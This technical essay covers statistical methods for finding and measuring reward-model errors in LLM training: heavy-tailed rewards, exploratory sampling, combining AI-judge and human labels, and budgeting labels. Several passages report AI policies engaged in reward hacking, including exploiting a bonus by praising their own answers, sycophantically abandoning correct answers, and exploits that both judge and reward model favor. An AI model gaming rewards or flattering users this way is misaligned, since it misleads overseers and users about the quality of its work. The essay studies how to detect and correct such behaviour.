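Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavier tails, they raised each score's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept the score's original sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

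Raising the scores to a power doesn't change their order, so the reward model still picks the same winner in every pair. Its accuracy on preference labels is therefore the same whether the tails are light or heavy, however many labels developers buy. Only the predicted probabilities change, and developers can't check the most extreme ones without labels on extreme outputs.

In another experiment, the team trained a policy to exploit a reward model, without altering the scores. A heavier tail appeared anyway under the KL penalty. Developers may therefore measure a lighter tail on ordinary outputs than they will face after strong optimization.

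Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse in both experiments. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare output makes it large. For the power-law policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the Rényi divergence is 18 nats. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. They also measured true quality with a second reward model, which may have errors of its own.

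### What a clean sample proves

If the current policy fails at rate μ, the chance that n on-policy outputs contain no failure is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives μ ≈ 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If raters find no failures in 3,000 on-policy outputs, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they find one, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%.

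The rule holds whatever the failures look like and however the reward model scores them. But it requires a random sample of on-policy outputs, so exploratory labels don't count toward the 3,000. At one minute per label, the 3,000 take 50 hours, and at seven minutes they take 350. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes ten times as long. Even 0.1% may be too high for a widely used model, since it allows up to 1,000 failures per million replies.

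Finding a failure can take far fewer labels. By the same arithmetic, if an exploratory sampler produces the failure at rate h, about 3/h labels give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Returns from any one sampler diminish quickly, since going from 300 labels to 600 only lowers the detectable rate from 1% to 0.5%. If developers use the extra labels on a different sampler, they can find failures that the first almost never produces. For detection, splitting labels across several different samplers is therefore usually better than taking one large sample from a single sampler.

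Finding no failures in an exploratory sample normally doesn't bound the failure rate of the current policy, π. Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception because its probabilities are known. With n = 256, it is at least 198 times as likely as π to produce any given output in the top 0.1% of scores for its prompt. If 1,000 best-of-256 picks contain no failures, then failures with scores this high make up less than 0.0015% of π's outputs. On-policy sampling would need about 200,000 labels to show this. Developers still need on-policy labels for failures with ordinary scores, which this bound doesn't cover.

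### Searching for reward errors

The most useful exploratory samplers for detection produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people may not like. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare outputs of a reference policy with outputs of a policy optimized for the current reward. If they prefer the reference outputs, the reward must be wrong somewhere that matters for training. The paper proves that total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and some further conditions hold.

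*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find exploits and a second, the auditor, to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The first model gets a high reward for outputs that the reward model scores highly and the auditor fails to detect. Later, during ordinary training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious outputs.

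On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy (here mainly giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the auditor, the rate was 36.4%. Retraining the reward model on the exploits instead gave 43.1%, so the exploits were useful even without the auditor. A model that had learned to exploit only coding rewards also became more sycophantic, which suggests that developers who find one exploit should check other kinds of task. An automatic rule chose which outputs counted as exploits when training the auditor, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels such a search would need.

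### From finding a failure to stating its frequency

Engineers distinguish between finding a failure and estimating its probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) apply this distinction to language models. Automated searches can find failures but don't show how probable they are, and direct sampling estimates their probability too imprecisely when they are rare.

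Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to close this gap for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured using about 4 billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling over inputs did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

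Importance sampling still has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it often finds none for the rarest tokens and then gives an estimate of exactly 0. They compared their own method with the best extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate. Theirs was usually more accurate when the evaluation penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the extrapolation method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Developers deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer an overestimate, and they should never report an estimate of 0 without an upper limit on the probability.

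Eshra and colleagues estimate small probabilities in stages. They sample prompts from a constructed distribution, keep those that lead to the most severe responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If three stages each keep a tenth of the sample and 30% of the final sample exceeds the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.0003. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. A program can measure length and repetition on a continuous scale, but for most reward errors, people would have to grade severity at each stage. The estimates also describe the constructed distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

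The closest match to the labeling problem is the work of Angell and colleagues with an altered copy of the model, described earlier. They report estimating failure probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. Their comparison is rough at this rate, because the 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a reference contain only one failure on average. Even at a rate of 0.001, where 10 failures are typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.0018.

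They also show how much a single sample can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per query, 74% of the queries had produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording also made a large difference. Paraphrasing one query raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know which prompts it covers.

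An automated judge labeled all these outputs. At one minute per answer, people would have needed about 2,600 hours per model to read the 156,500 answers (500 samples for each of 313 queries). The estimates therefore describe how often the judge labels an output as harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that a sufficiently capable model could produce harmful outputs that it misses.

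### False alarms and repeat labels

Human raters make mistakes as well, and when failures are rare, most reported failures can be false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and raters report a failure on 5% of harmless outputs. Then 10,000 on-policy labels will include about 10 real failures and 500 false alarms, so only 2% of the reports will be correct. Subtracting 5% from the reported rate doesn't help much, because the standard error of that rate is 0.22 percentage points, about twice the true failure rate. Developers would also have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly.

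A 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic for preference labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the worse output at most 5% of the time only if the two outputs' true scores differ by at least 2.9. Developers can get a lower false-alarm rate if they ask raters a narrower question, such as whether a reply cites an invented source, instead of counting every disagreement with the reward model.

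They can also ask more raters and count a failure only when all of them report it. If the errors are independent, the chance that three raters all report a failure on a harmless output is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. In 10,000 outputs, that leaves about one false alarm instead of 500. However, this rule also misses more of the real failures. If each rater recognizes 90% of them, all three will recognize only 73%, or about 7 of the 10.

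Labeling every output three times would take 30,000 labels. Requesting another label only when every rater so far has reported a failure takes roughly 10,540, because the second rater sees about 510 outputs and the third about 33. This gives the same unanimous failure verdicts with about 5% more labels than a single pass.

The calculation depends heavily on raters making mistakes independently. If 1% of harmless outputs mislead everyone, about 100 false alarms will remain no matter how many people vote. Raters can also all miss the same failure, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done with broken web addresses, and repeat labels won't reveal it. For outputs that look convincing, one expert check may be more useful than three more ordinary votes.

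The rule of three gives a looser limit on the failure rate when labelers miss some failures. If requiring three unanimous votes catches 73% of failures, 3,000 outputs with no confirmed failure put the upper limit at 0.14%, not 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 4,100 outputs with no confirmed failure.

Exploratory sampling makes false alarms less of a problem for finding failures. If an exploratory sampler produces failures 2% of the time, 1,000 labels with a 5% false-alarm rate contain about 20 real failures and 49 false alarms. More than a quarter of the reported failures are then real, compared with 2% of those reported for on-policy outputs.

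When developers estimate a failure rate, however, exploratory sampling can make each false alarm more harmful. In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 0.001 under π and 0.2 under e, an even split gives each real failure a weight of about 0.01 and each ordinary output a weight of 1.11. One false alarm on an ordinary output therefore adds as much to the estimate as 112 real failures. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the estimate would be about 5.1% instead of 0.1%. Developers who can't recheck every reported failure should start with those with the largest weights.

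### Auditing checkpoints

Reward hacking that starts during training leaves a record in the model's saved checkpoints. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created cases of reward hacking with a known cause to test whether an auditor could find when the hacking began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI judge, plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for its own answer. This let them track the judge's original score and the bonus separately.

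The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the point where the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring outputs, which ranged from step 68 to step 478. The onset came earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, probably because training reinforced the two together. In one medical run, the model learned to praise itself, and its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

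An AI agent then looked for the onset in the training records. It could see the prompts, outputs, scoring criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late checkpoints, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down the interval in which the change began. It found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, though still within the range of plausible onsets. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. A single answer with a little self-praise looks normal, so the problem becomes clear only from the change over time.

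General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases, though they dated them less accurately, so comparing checkpoints may matter more than the specialized design. The main test added only one bias at a time and included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without hacking.

Human raters could use the same strategy. If developers have saved 50 checkpoints and the behavior persists once it becomes common, raters can check the middle checkpoint, decide which half contains the onset, and repeat. Six rounds of 50 labels are enough, for a total of 300 labels instead of the 2,500 needed to check every checkpoint. Raters first have to recognize the behavior, and comparing outputs from an early and a late checkpoint on the same prompts is a good way to find it. The method works only for behavior that has become common, so a policy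 that exploits the reward in one output per 100,000 would almost always pass the audit.

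## Combining human labels with labels from an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that evaluates outputs in place of a person. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 judgments from each of several judges. The cheapest judge cost about 6 cents in total and the most expensive cost $20. The same number of human labels, at well over a dollar each, would have cost thousands of dollars, so developers can afford to have a judge label every output they sample. The judge's mistakes bias its average verdict, but developers can use a small number of human labels to measure and remove that bias.

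### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose developers draw N outputs from the current policy π and want to know how often people prefer them to a standard reply. For output i, let hᵢ be 1 if a rater prefers the output and 0 otherwise, and let gᵢ be the judge's verdict on the same comparison. The judge labels all N outputs, and developers send output i to a rater with probability pᵢ. The difference estimator of the win rate is

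μ̂ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − gᵢ) / pᵢ

where the first sum covers all N outputs and the second only those with a human label. Output i enters the second sum with probability pᵢ, so after division by pᵢ it contributes hᵢ − gᵢ on average. The judge's verdicts cancel, and the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for computing confidence intervals. In its basic form, every output has the same chance of a human label, so with n labels each pᵢ is n/N.

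The variance is

Var(μ̂) = (1/N) · [ Var(h) + average of (h − g)² (1/p − 1) ]

The variation in human preferences, Var(h), is now divided by the number of judged outputs instead of the number of human labels. Human labels affect only the second term, in which (h − g)² is 1 if the rater and the judge disagree and 0 if they agree. Outputs that the judge labels correctly add nothing to this term, so human labels are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong.

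The same formulas give the reward model's error rate if h records whether the rater disagrees with the reward model and g records whether the judge does. Redefining them this way changes at most the sign of h − g, so the best places for human labels stay the same.

### 100,000 judged outputs and 1,000 human labels

Suppose a judge labels 100,000 outputs and raters label a random 1,000 of them. Raters prefer half of the outputs to the standard reply, and the judge errs equally often in both directions. If the judge agrees with raters 90% of the time, the variance of the combined estimate is (0.25 + 0.1 × 99)/100,000, which gives a standard error of 1.01 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 1.58 points. If the judge agrees only 70% of the time, the standard error is 1.73 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

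*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the judge's verdict g by a coefficient in both sums, which makes g a control variate. In this example, the best coefficient is the correlation between h and g, which is 0.8 for the 90% judge and 0.4 for the 70% judge.

| Judge's agreement with raters | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best coefficient | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
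| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge | 1.58 points | 1.58 points | 1,000 |
| 70% | 1.73 points | 1.45 points | 1,190 |
| 90% | 1.01 points | 0.96 points | 2,730 |

The 70% row is more realistic for general preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the researchers chose independently, a judge could agree with a researcher at most about 84% of the time, because even a judge that always picked the answer researchers were more likely to choose would miss their random variation. A judge may reach 90% on narrower questions, such as whether a reply cites an invented source.

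More judgments would hardly help. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best fraction of judged outputs to send to people:

√( (cost of a judgment / cost of a human label) · E / (Var(h) − E) )

where E is the average of (h − g)². At 0.4 cents per judgment and $1.40 per human label, this is about 4% for the 90% judge, or roughly 23,000 judged outputs for 1,000 human labels. Judging the other 77,000 lowers the standard error only from 1.03 to 1.01 points.

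### Sending people where the judge is likely to be wrong

In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) let the probability pᵢ of collecting a human label vary from output to output. They showed that, for a fixed number of human labels, the variance of the estimate is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to the square root of the expected (h − g)², where h is the human label and g is the judge's label. For yes-or-no verdicts, the expected (h − g)² is the probability that the judge is wrong.

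Suppose the 90% judge is wrong on 2.5% of 80,000 easy outputs and on 40% of the other 20,000. With full correction, three ways of assigning 1,000 human labels give these standard errors:

| Probability of a human label | Labels on easy outputs | Labels on hard outputs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same for every output | 800 | 200 | 1.01 points |
| Proportional to the probability of error | 200 | 800 | 1.01 points |
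| Proportional to its square root | 500 | 500 | 0.81 points |

Labeling by the square-root rule is as effective as assigning about 1,560 labels at random. Labeling in proportion to the error probability itself gives the easy outputs so few labels that the entire gain disappears. Zrnic and Candès still start from this proportional rule in practice for yes-or-no labels, estimating the error probability from the model's own confidence.

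They then mix in a uniform share τ:

pᵢ = (1 − τ) · (error-guided probability) + τ · n/N

Their default is τ = 0.5 when labels arrive one at a time. In this example, this gives the average of the table's first two rows, which equals the optimal third row.

The uniform share is a defensive component, because the judged outputs come from π and labeling a random one is the same as drawing an on-policy output. Relative to random labeling, a labeled output has a weight of n/(N pᵢ), which can't exceed 1/τ, just as weights couldn't exceed 1/α in the mix of on-policy and exploratory outputs. At τ = 0.5, the judge's errors add at most about twice as much variance as they would under random labeling, however misleading the judge's confidence is. If the judged outputs come from the mixture q instead of π, each term also needs the weight π/q, and the overall limit is 1/(ατ).

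Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from the data. They estimate the judge's errors from a first batch of human labels and allow for mistakes in that estimate. In three text-labeling tasks, sampling directly by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave very wide confidence intervals, while their method was essentially never worse than either random or error-guided sampling. They recommend a geometric average of the two probabilities instead of the ordinary average above. An equal geometric average turns the table's second row into the optimal third row for any pattern of errors. However, it doesn't limit the weights, because an output with a guided probability near zero can still have a probability near zero after averaging.

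### How many labels judges have saved

With the best coefficient and plenty of judged outputs, a judge saves a fraction of the human labels equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 saved 12.2% of the labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model saved 8.3% as released and 24.8% after fine-tuning on votes about other models. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark, GPT-4 saved 11.9% and the fine-tuned model saved 12.6%. Under the assumptions of the 100,000-output example, savings of 12% and 25% correspond to judges that agree with people 67% and 75% of the time.

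The larger saving that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues report on Chatbot Arena came from an experiment that used Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of human raters. They reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget, and their judge was a smaller Google model fine-tuned to predict Gemini's answers. An AI model's labels are easier for another model to predict than people's labels. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter reward model saved 22.8% of the labels when GPT-4 replaced the human raters, compared with 10.6% when people did the labeling.

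Developers can get much of the benefit by using the judge's scores only to group the outputs. They sort the outputs by score, divide them into groups, have people label the same fraction of each group, and average the human labels, weighting each group by its size. With the 90% judge in the example, using two groups, one for each verdict, gives the same 0.96 points as the best coefficient. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines such groups with a separate correction in each and can also label a larger fraction of some groups than others.

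Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested these steps separately on human labels from three preference datasets and 19 question-answering systems. People had labeled every item, so the team could reveal a quarter of the labels and compare each estimate with the result from all of them. On the preference data, sampling without the ten score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them, so it would have needed roughly 5% to 40% more labels for the same precision. With the groups, the best possible linear correction within each group reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

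Moving labels toward groups where the judge was unsure had much less predictable effects, changing the error by between −49.5% and +71.7% across the question-answering systems. With 250 labels, an adaptation of Li, Zrnic and Candès's active method beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple score groups for only four. Score groups with equal sampling rates are therefore a better default than error-guided sampling, unless earlier human labels show that the judge's confidence is reliable.

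### Correcting the training loss

Developers can apply the same correction to the loss for fitting a reward model. They first compute the average loss on the judge's labels. For each pair that a human also labeled, they subtract the loss on the judge's label from the loss on the human label, then add the weighted average of these differences to the first average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the human and the judge disagree, the size of this difference is exactly the gap between the reward model's scores for the two outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops corrections of this kind for DPO. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for image generators, a corrected loss performed competitively with all-human training and used substantially fewer human labels.

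With a large reward model, the correction can make the loss fall without limit. If people label 1% of the pairs, each disagreement has a weight of 100, and a network that memorizes those few pairs can keep lowering its loss by widening their score gaps. Developers can prevent this by regularizing the reward model or reducing the weights.

### When the judge and the reward model share a blind spot

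Error-guided sampling relies on the judge assigning high error probabilities to the labels it gets wrong. Suppose that 1% of the current policy's outputs contain an exploit that both the reward model and the judge favor, and that the judge estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on each. Human raters would reject all of these outputs. Under the square-root rule, the 1,000 human labels include 0.4 exploits on average, compared with 10 under random sampling. There is a 67% chance that they include none, in which case the estimated win rate is about one percentage point too high and the labels contain no evidence of the error. If one exploit does appear, it lowers the estimate by 2.5 points.

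Liu and colleagues found a milder case in real data. For one question-answering system, the judge was almost certain that the cited evidence supported the highest-scoring answers, but people agreed for only 77% of them. Because the judge was so confident, this group received five labels instead of 25, and the error of the overall estimate rose by 71.7%.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a fast classifier with three language models on benchmarks with human judgments. When the classifier was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. Some of the overlap may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed but the judges weren't given.

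Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges provided only about two effective votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture.

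These studies compare judges with one another, but a judge could share even more blind spots with the reward model used in training. Some developers use an AI judge to supply the training reward, and if the same judge then checks that reward, all the blind spots are shared. Fine-tuning a judge on the reward model's preference labels raises the same concern, because both models then lack labels for the same outputs, even though fine-tuning gave the largest savings in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Developers should therefore prefer a judge with a different base model and different training data, though this only reduces the risk.

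### How large the random share should be

The random share has to include enough labels to catch a blind spot without help from the judge. By the rule of three, a blind spot that covers a fraction b of the current policy's outputs takes about 3/b random labels, so

τ ≈ 3 / (n b)

The number of random labels matters more than their share of the total. With 1,000 human labels, τ = 0.3 provides 300 random labels, enough for a blind spot of 1%, and τ = 0.6 provides 600, enough for one of 0.5%. With 10,000 human labels, τ = 0.1 provides 1,000 random labels, enough for a blind spot of 0.3%.

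This protection increases the standard error only slightly. In the example with easy and hard outputs, adding a random share of 0.3 to the square-root rule raises the standard error from 0.81 to 0.82 points, and a share of 0.5 raises it to 0.85. With about 1,000 labels, a share between 0.3 and 0.5 is reasonable, and it should be higher if the judge and the reward model are closely related. Sampling every score group at the same rate provides the most protection, because every output then has the same chance of getting a human label.

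Raters also have to notice the blind spot when examples of it appear in the sample. With τ = 0.5, the 500 random labels would contain about five exploits among about 50 ordinary disagreements between raters and the judge. Developers should first recheck the disagreements where both the judge and the reward model were confident.

Finding a blind spot that covers one on-policy output in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labels on randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of success, which is more than developers can afford. In the earlier best-of-256 example, about 2.5% of the picks contained such an exploit, so labeling 120 of them would give the same chance, provided that developers choose the 120 at random rather than letting the judge select them.

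## Setting the shares and revising them each round

Developers with several samplers can use a small first batch of labels to decide how to divide the rest. He and Owen draw a pilot sample with equal shares for all samplers, use it to estimate how the variance depends on the shares, and then draw the main sample with the shares that minimize the estimated variance.

### Estimating the best shares from a pilot

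Let α_j be the share of labels that go to sampler e_j, where one of the samplers is the current policy π. Write q_α for the mixture with these shares and q₀ for the pilot's mixture. From m pilot outputs, developers compute

V(α) = (1/m) Σ f(yᵢ)² π(yᵢ)² / ( q_α(yᵢ) q₀(yᵢ) )

On average this equals σ² + μ² for a main sample with shares α. Only q_α depends on the shares, so developers can use the same pilot to evaluate any division of the labels without buying more. Each term is a constant divided by a weighted sum of the shares, so V is convex and a search for its minimum can't get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. He and Owen prove that the problem stays convex if developers choose the control variate's coefficients along with the shares. It also stays convex if they estimate several failure rates from one batch and minimize the largest variance or a weighted sum of the variances.

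Errors in the shares raise the variance more than errors in the coefficients. A small error in a coefficient raises the variance in proportion to the square of the error. But the best share for a sampler is often 0, the lowest share allowed, and there the variance can rise in direct proportion to the error.

### Two simulations with opposite answers

He and Owen tested the method on two problems with a normal distribution as π. In the first, f was positive everywhere and grew without limit near one point. In the second, f was 1 in eight small corner regions and 0 elsewhere. The samplers included good and bad guesses about where to look, and every sampler got at least a tenth of an equal share.

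| | Singular function | Rare event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of samplers, including the ordinary distribution | 51 | 109 |
| Draws in the pilot and main samples | 10,000 and 500,000 | 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Share of the ordinary distribution | 48% to 53% | At most 0.13% |
| Variance reduction compared with equal shares | 19 to 22 times | About 25 times |
| Variance reduction compared with ordinary sampling | 28 to 33 times | About 1,670 times |

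The method gave the ordinary distribution π, which is the defensive component, about half the draws in the singular-function problem and almost none in the rare-event problem, where it wasn't among the ten largest shares. The shares differ because the ideal sampler is proportional to |f|π, where f is the function being averaged. With the singular function, nearly every ordinary draw adds something to the average, so the ideal sampler overlaps heavily with π. In the rare-event problem, only one ordinary draw in 15,000 lands in a corner, and the others add nothing. One corner held 15/16 of the event's probability, and two samplers centered there got 84% of the draws.

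Estimating how often raters disagree with the reward model is closer to the first problem, because disagreements occur among all kinds of output, while measuring a rare exploit is closer to the second. But He and Owen had placed samplers at all eight corners, so the method was never tested on a failure in a place nobody had thought of.

### Why every sampler needs a floor

If f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, only failures contribute to V(α). A kind of failure missing from the pilot therefore adds nothing to the estimated variance, and minimizing that estimate gives no labels to a sampler that is useful only for finding that kind of failure.

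A pilot can lead to a poor choice of shares, as in the earlier example where the exploratory sampler neglects a tenth of the failures. The best on-policy share there is 84%, which gives a relative standard error of 38% with 1,000 labels. An evenly split pilot of 1,000 labels has a 95% chance of containing none of the neglected failures. In that case, the estimated V is lowest at an on-policy share of 0, where the true relative standard error is 316%. If one neglected failure appears, its estimated contribution to V is 20 times too large, and the minimum moves to an on-policy share of 96%. Requiring an on-policy share of at least 10% would reduce the relative standard error in the first case from 316% to 96%.

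Floors are cheap by comparison. Suppose there are J samplers, each with a share of at least ε, and K of them would otherwise have got less than ε. With the best control variate, the floors multiply the lowest possible variance by at most

(1 − εJ + εK) / (1 − εJ)

With four samplers, K is at most 3, so a 5% floor raises the variance by at most 19% and a 10% floor by at most 50%. He and Owen's theorem, as printed, adds 1 to this ratio. That must be a mistake, because the factor would then approach 2 as the floor approached 0, and a floor of 0 doesn't raise the variance. Their proof gives the ratio without the added 1. A simple case is consistent with the proof. If the best sampler would otherwise get all the labels, it still gets at least 85% of them under 5% floors, so the variance grows by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

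Economists face the same problem when they divide participants between a treatment group and a control group. The usual formula, the Neyman allocation, assigns participants to each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) points out that if all the pilot outcomes in one group are the same, the formula assigns nobody to that group in the main experiment. In simulations based on four field experiments, following the formula after a pilot of 30 gave an infinite average loss in six of nine cases, while an equal split raised the variance by at most 5.6%. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that the formula can do worse than an equal split however large the main experiment is, particularly when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Weighted failures behave much like heavy-tailed outcomes, since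 most labels contribute 0 and a few contribute a lot.

Yamin has reservations about fixed floors, because a high floor keeps the shares far from the best ones even after the evidence is clear, and a low one gives little protection. Yamin instead suggests computing a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applying the formula to the midpoints, which keeps the shares equal until the pilot is informative. Developers can do something similar by starting with high floors and lowering them as failures accumulate.

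Yamin derives a balanced pilot size of about n^(2/3), or 466 labels out of 10,000. The proof covers two-group experiments, and finding rare failures requires more labels. 300 labels per sampler are usually enough to find a failure that occurs in 1% of its outputs, so a pilot with four samplers would need 1,200. A simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos suggests an even larger first stage. They ranked 100 items by pairing them at random for some rounds and then by current score, and an even split between the two stages did better on average than other splits. However, two methods that used results to choose pairs from the second round onward did better still.

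### A budget of 10,000 labels

The plan below has two rounds of labeling and training, followed by an audit of the policy developers intend to release. The shares are illustrative. As before, each label compares one sampled output with a standard reply.

| Use | Current policy | Best-of-16 | Best-of-256 | Fourth sampler | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round one, pilot | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
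| Round one, main batch | 720 | 240 | 1,200 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Round two | 1,140 | 760 | 1,140 | 760 | 3,800 |
| Final audit | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Repeat labels | – | – | – | – | 600 |

In round one, the fourth sampler is a policy trained with an optimism bonus. At the pace that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, the pilot takes about half a week.

The audit consists of random outputs from the final policy, each to a different prompt, and developers keep it out of all training. If raters find no failures, the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. One failure raises the limit to 0.24%. Developers could instead audit two policies with 1,000 labels each, but the limit for each would be 0.3% even with no failures, and the first audit would cover a policy they had already replaced.

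Only reported failures get repeat labels, under the three-vote rule described earlier. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, ruling out the false alarms among the 9,400 first labels takes about 490 repeats, leaving about 110 for confirming real failures. If each rater catches 90% of real failures, the limit set by a clean audit rises to about 0.2% under this rule.

Labeling everything twice would be a poor use of the budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one rating for each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than collecting two for each of n/2. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Developers should therefore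 spread the first labels over many people and send each repeat to someone new.

### What a discovered exploit changes

Suppose the first policy produces the exploit from the best-of-n example with probability 0.0001 on every prompt, and the exploit scores higher than any other output. On average, the 300 best-of-256 picks in the pilot contain about eight exploits, and the other 900 outputs contain 0.5. Minimizing V would send almost everything to best-of-256. With floors of 30% for the current policy and 10% for each of the others, best-of-256 gets 50% of the main batch. This at most doubles the variance compared with using only best-of-256, provided that developers use the control variate.

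By the end of round one, the 3,600 labels include about 39 instances of the exploit, each with a weight of about 0.009. Developers can then estimate the exploit's rate at 0.01%, with a relative standard error of 16%. On-policy sampling would need about 390,000 labels to match that precision. Although the exploit is rare at this point, training could still make it common.

Developers now retrain the reward model on these labels, which changes the samplers. Best-of-256 uses the reward model to rank outputs, so if the correction works, the outputs it selects will no longer contain the exploit, and the pilot's estimates will no longer apply to it. Developers can treat the first 300 outputs from each sampler in round two as a new pilot and use the results to adjust the remaining shares.

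They also need to check that the exploit is gone. The final audit can't show this, because at the old rate its 2,000 on-policy outputs would contain only 0.2 exploits on average. The discarded reward model is more useful because it still ranks the exploit first. In round two, the fourth sampler draws 256 outputs from the new policy for each pick and keeps the one the old reward model scores highest. If the exploit were as common as before, about 19 of 760 such picks would contain it. If none do, its rate is below about 0.0015%.

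This sampler replaces the optimism-bonus policy, whose 540 labels in round one revealed no new failure. The bonus policy could still produce some unknown failure in up to 0.6% of its outputs, so it may still be useful. If round one had revealed no exploit at all, the failure counts would give no reason to favor any sampler, and equal exploratory shares would be better for round two.

### When to label again

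As training changes the policy, developers need to know when their labels are too old and which kind to buy next. One warning sign is a high average squared importance weight, a measure from the error bound by Tang and colleagues. When the average is 4, the reward error on the current policy's outputs can be twice the error on the labeled outputs. Tang and colleagues also split this measure into one part for prompts and one for responses. If the part for prompts is large, new responses to old prompts won't help.

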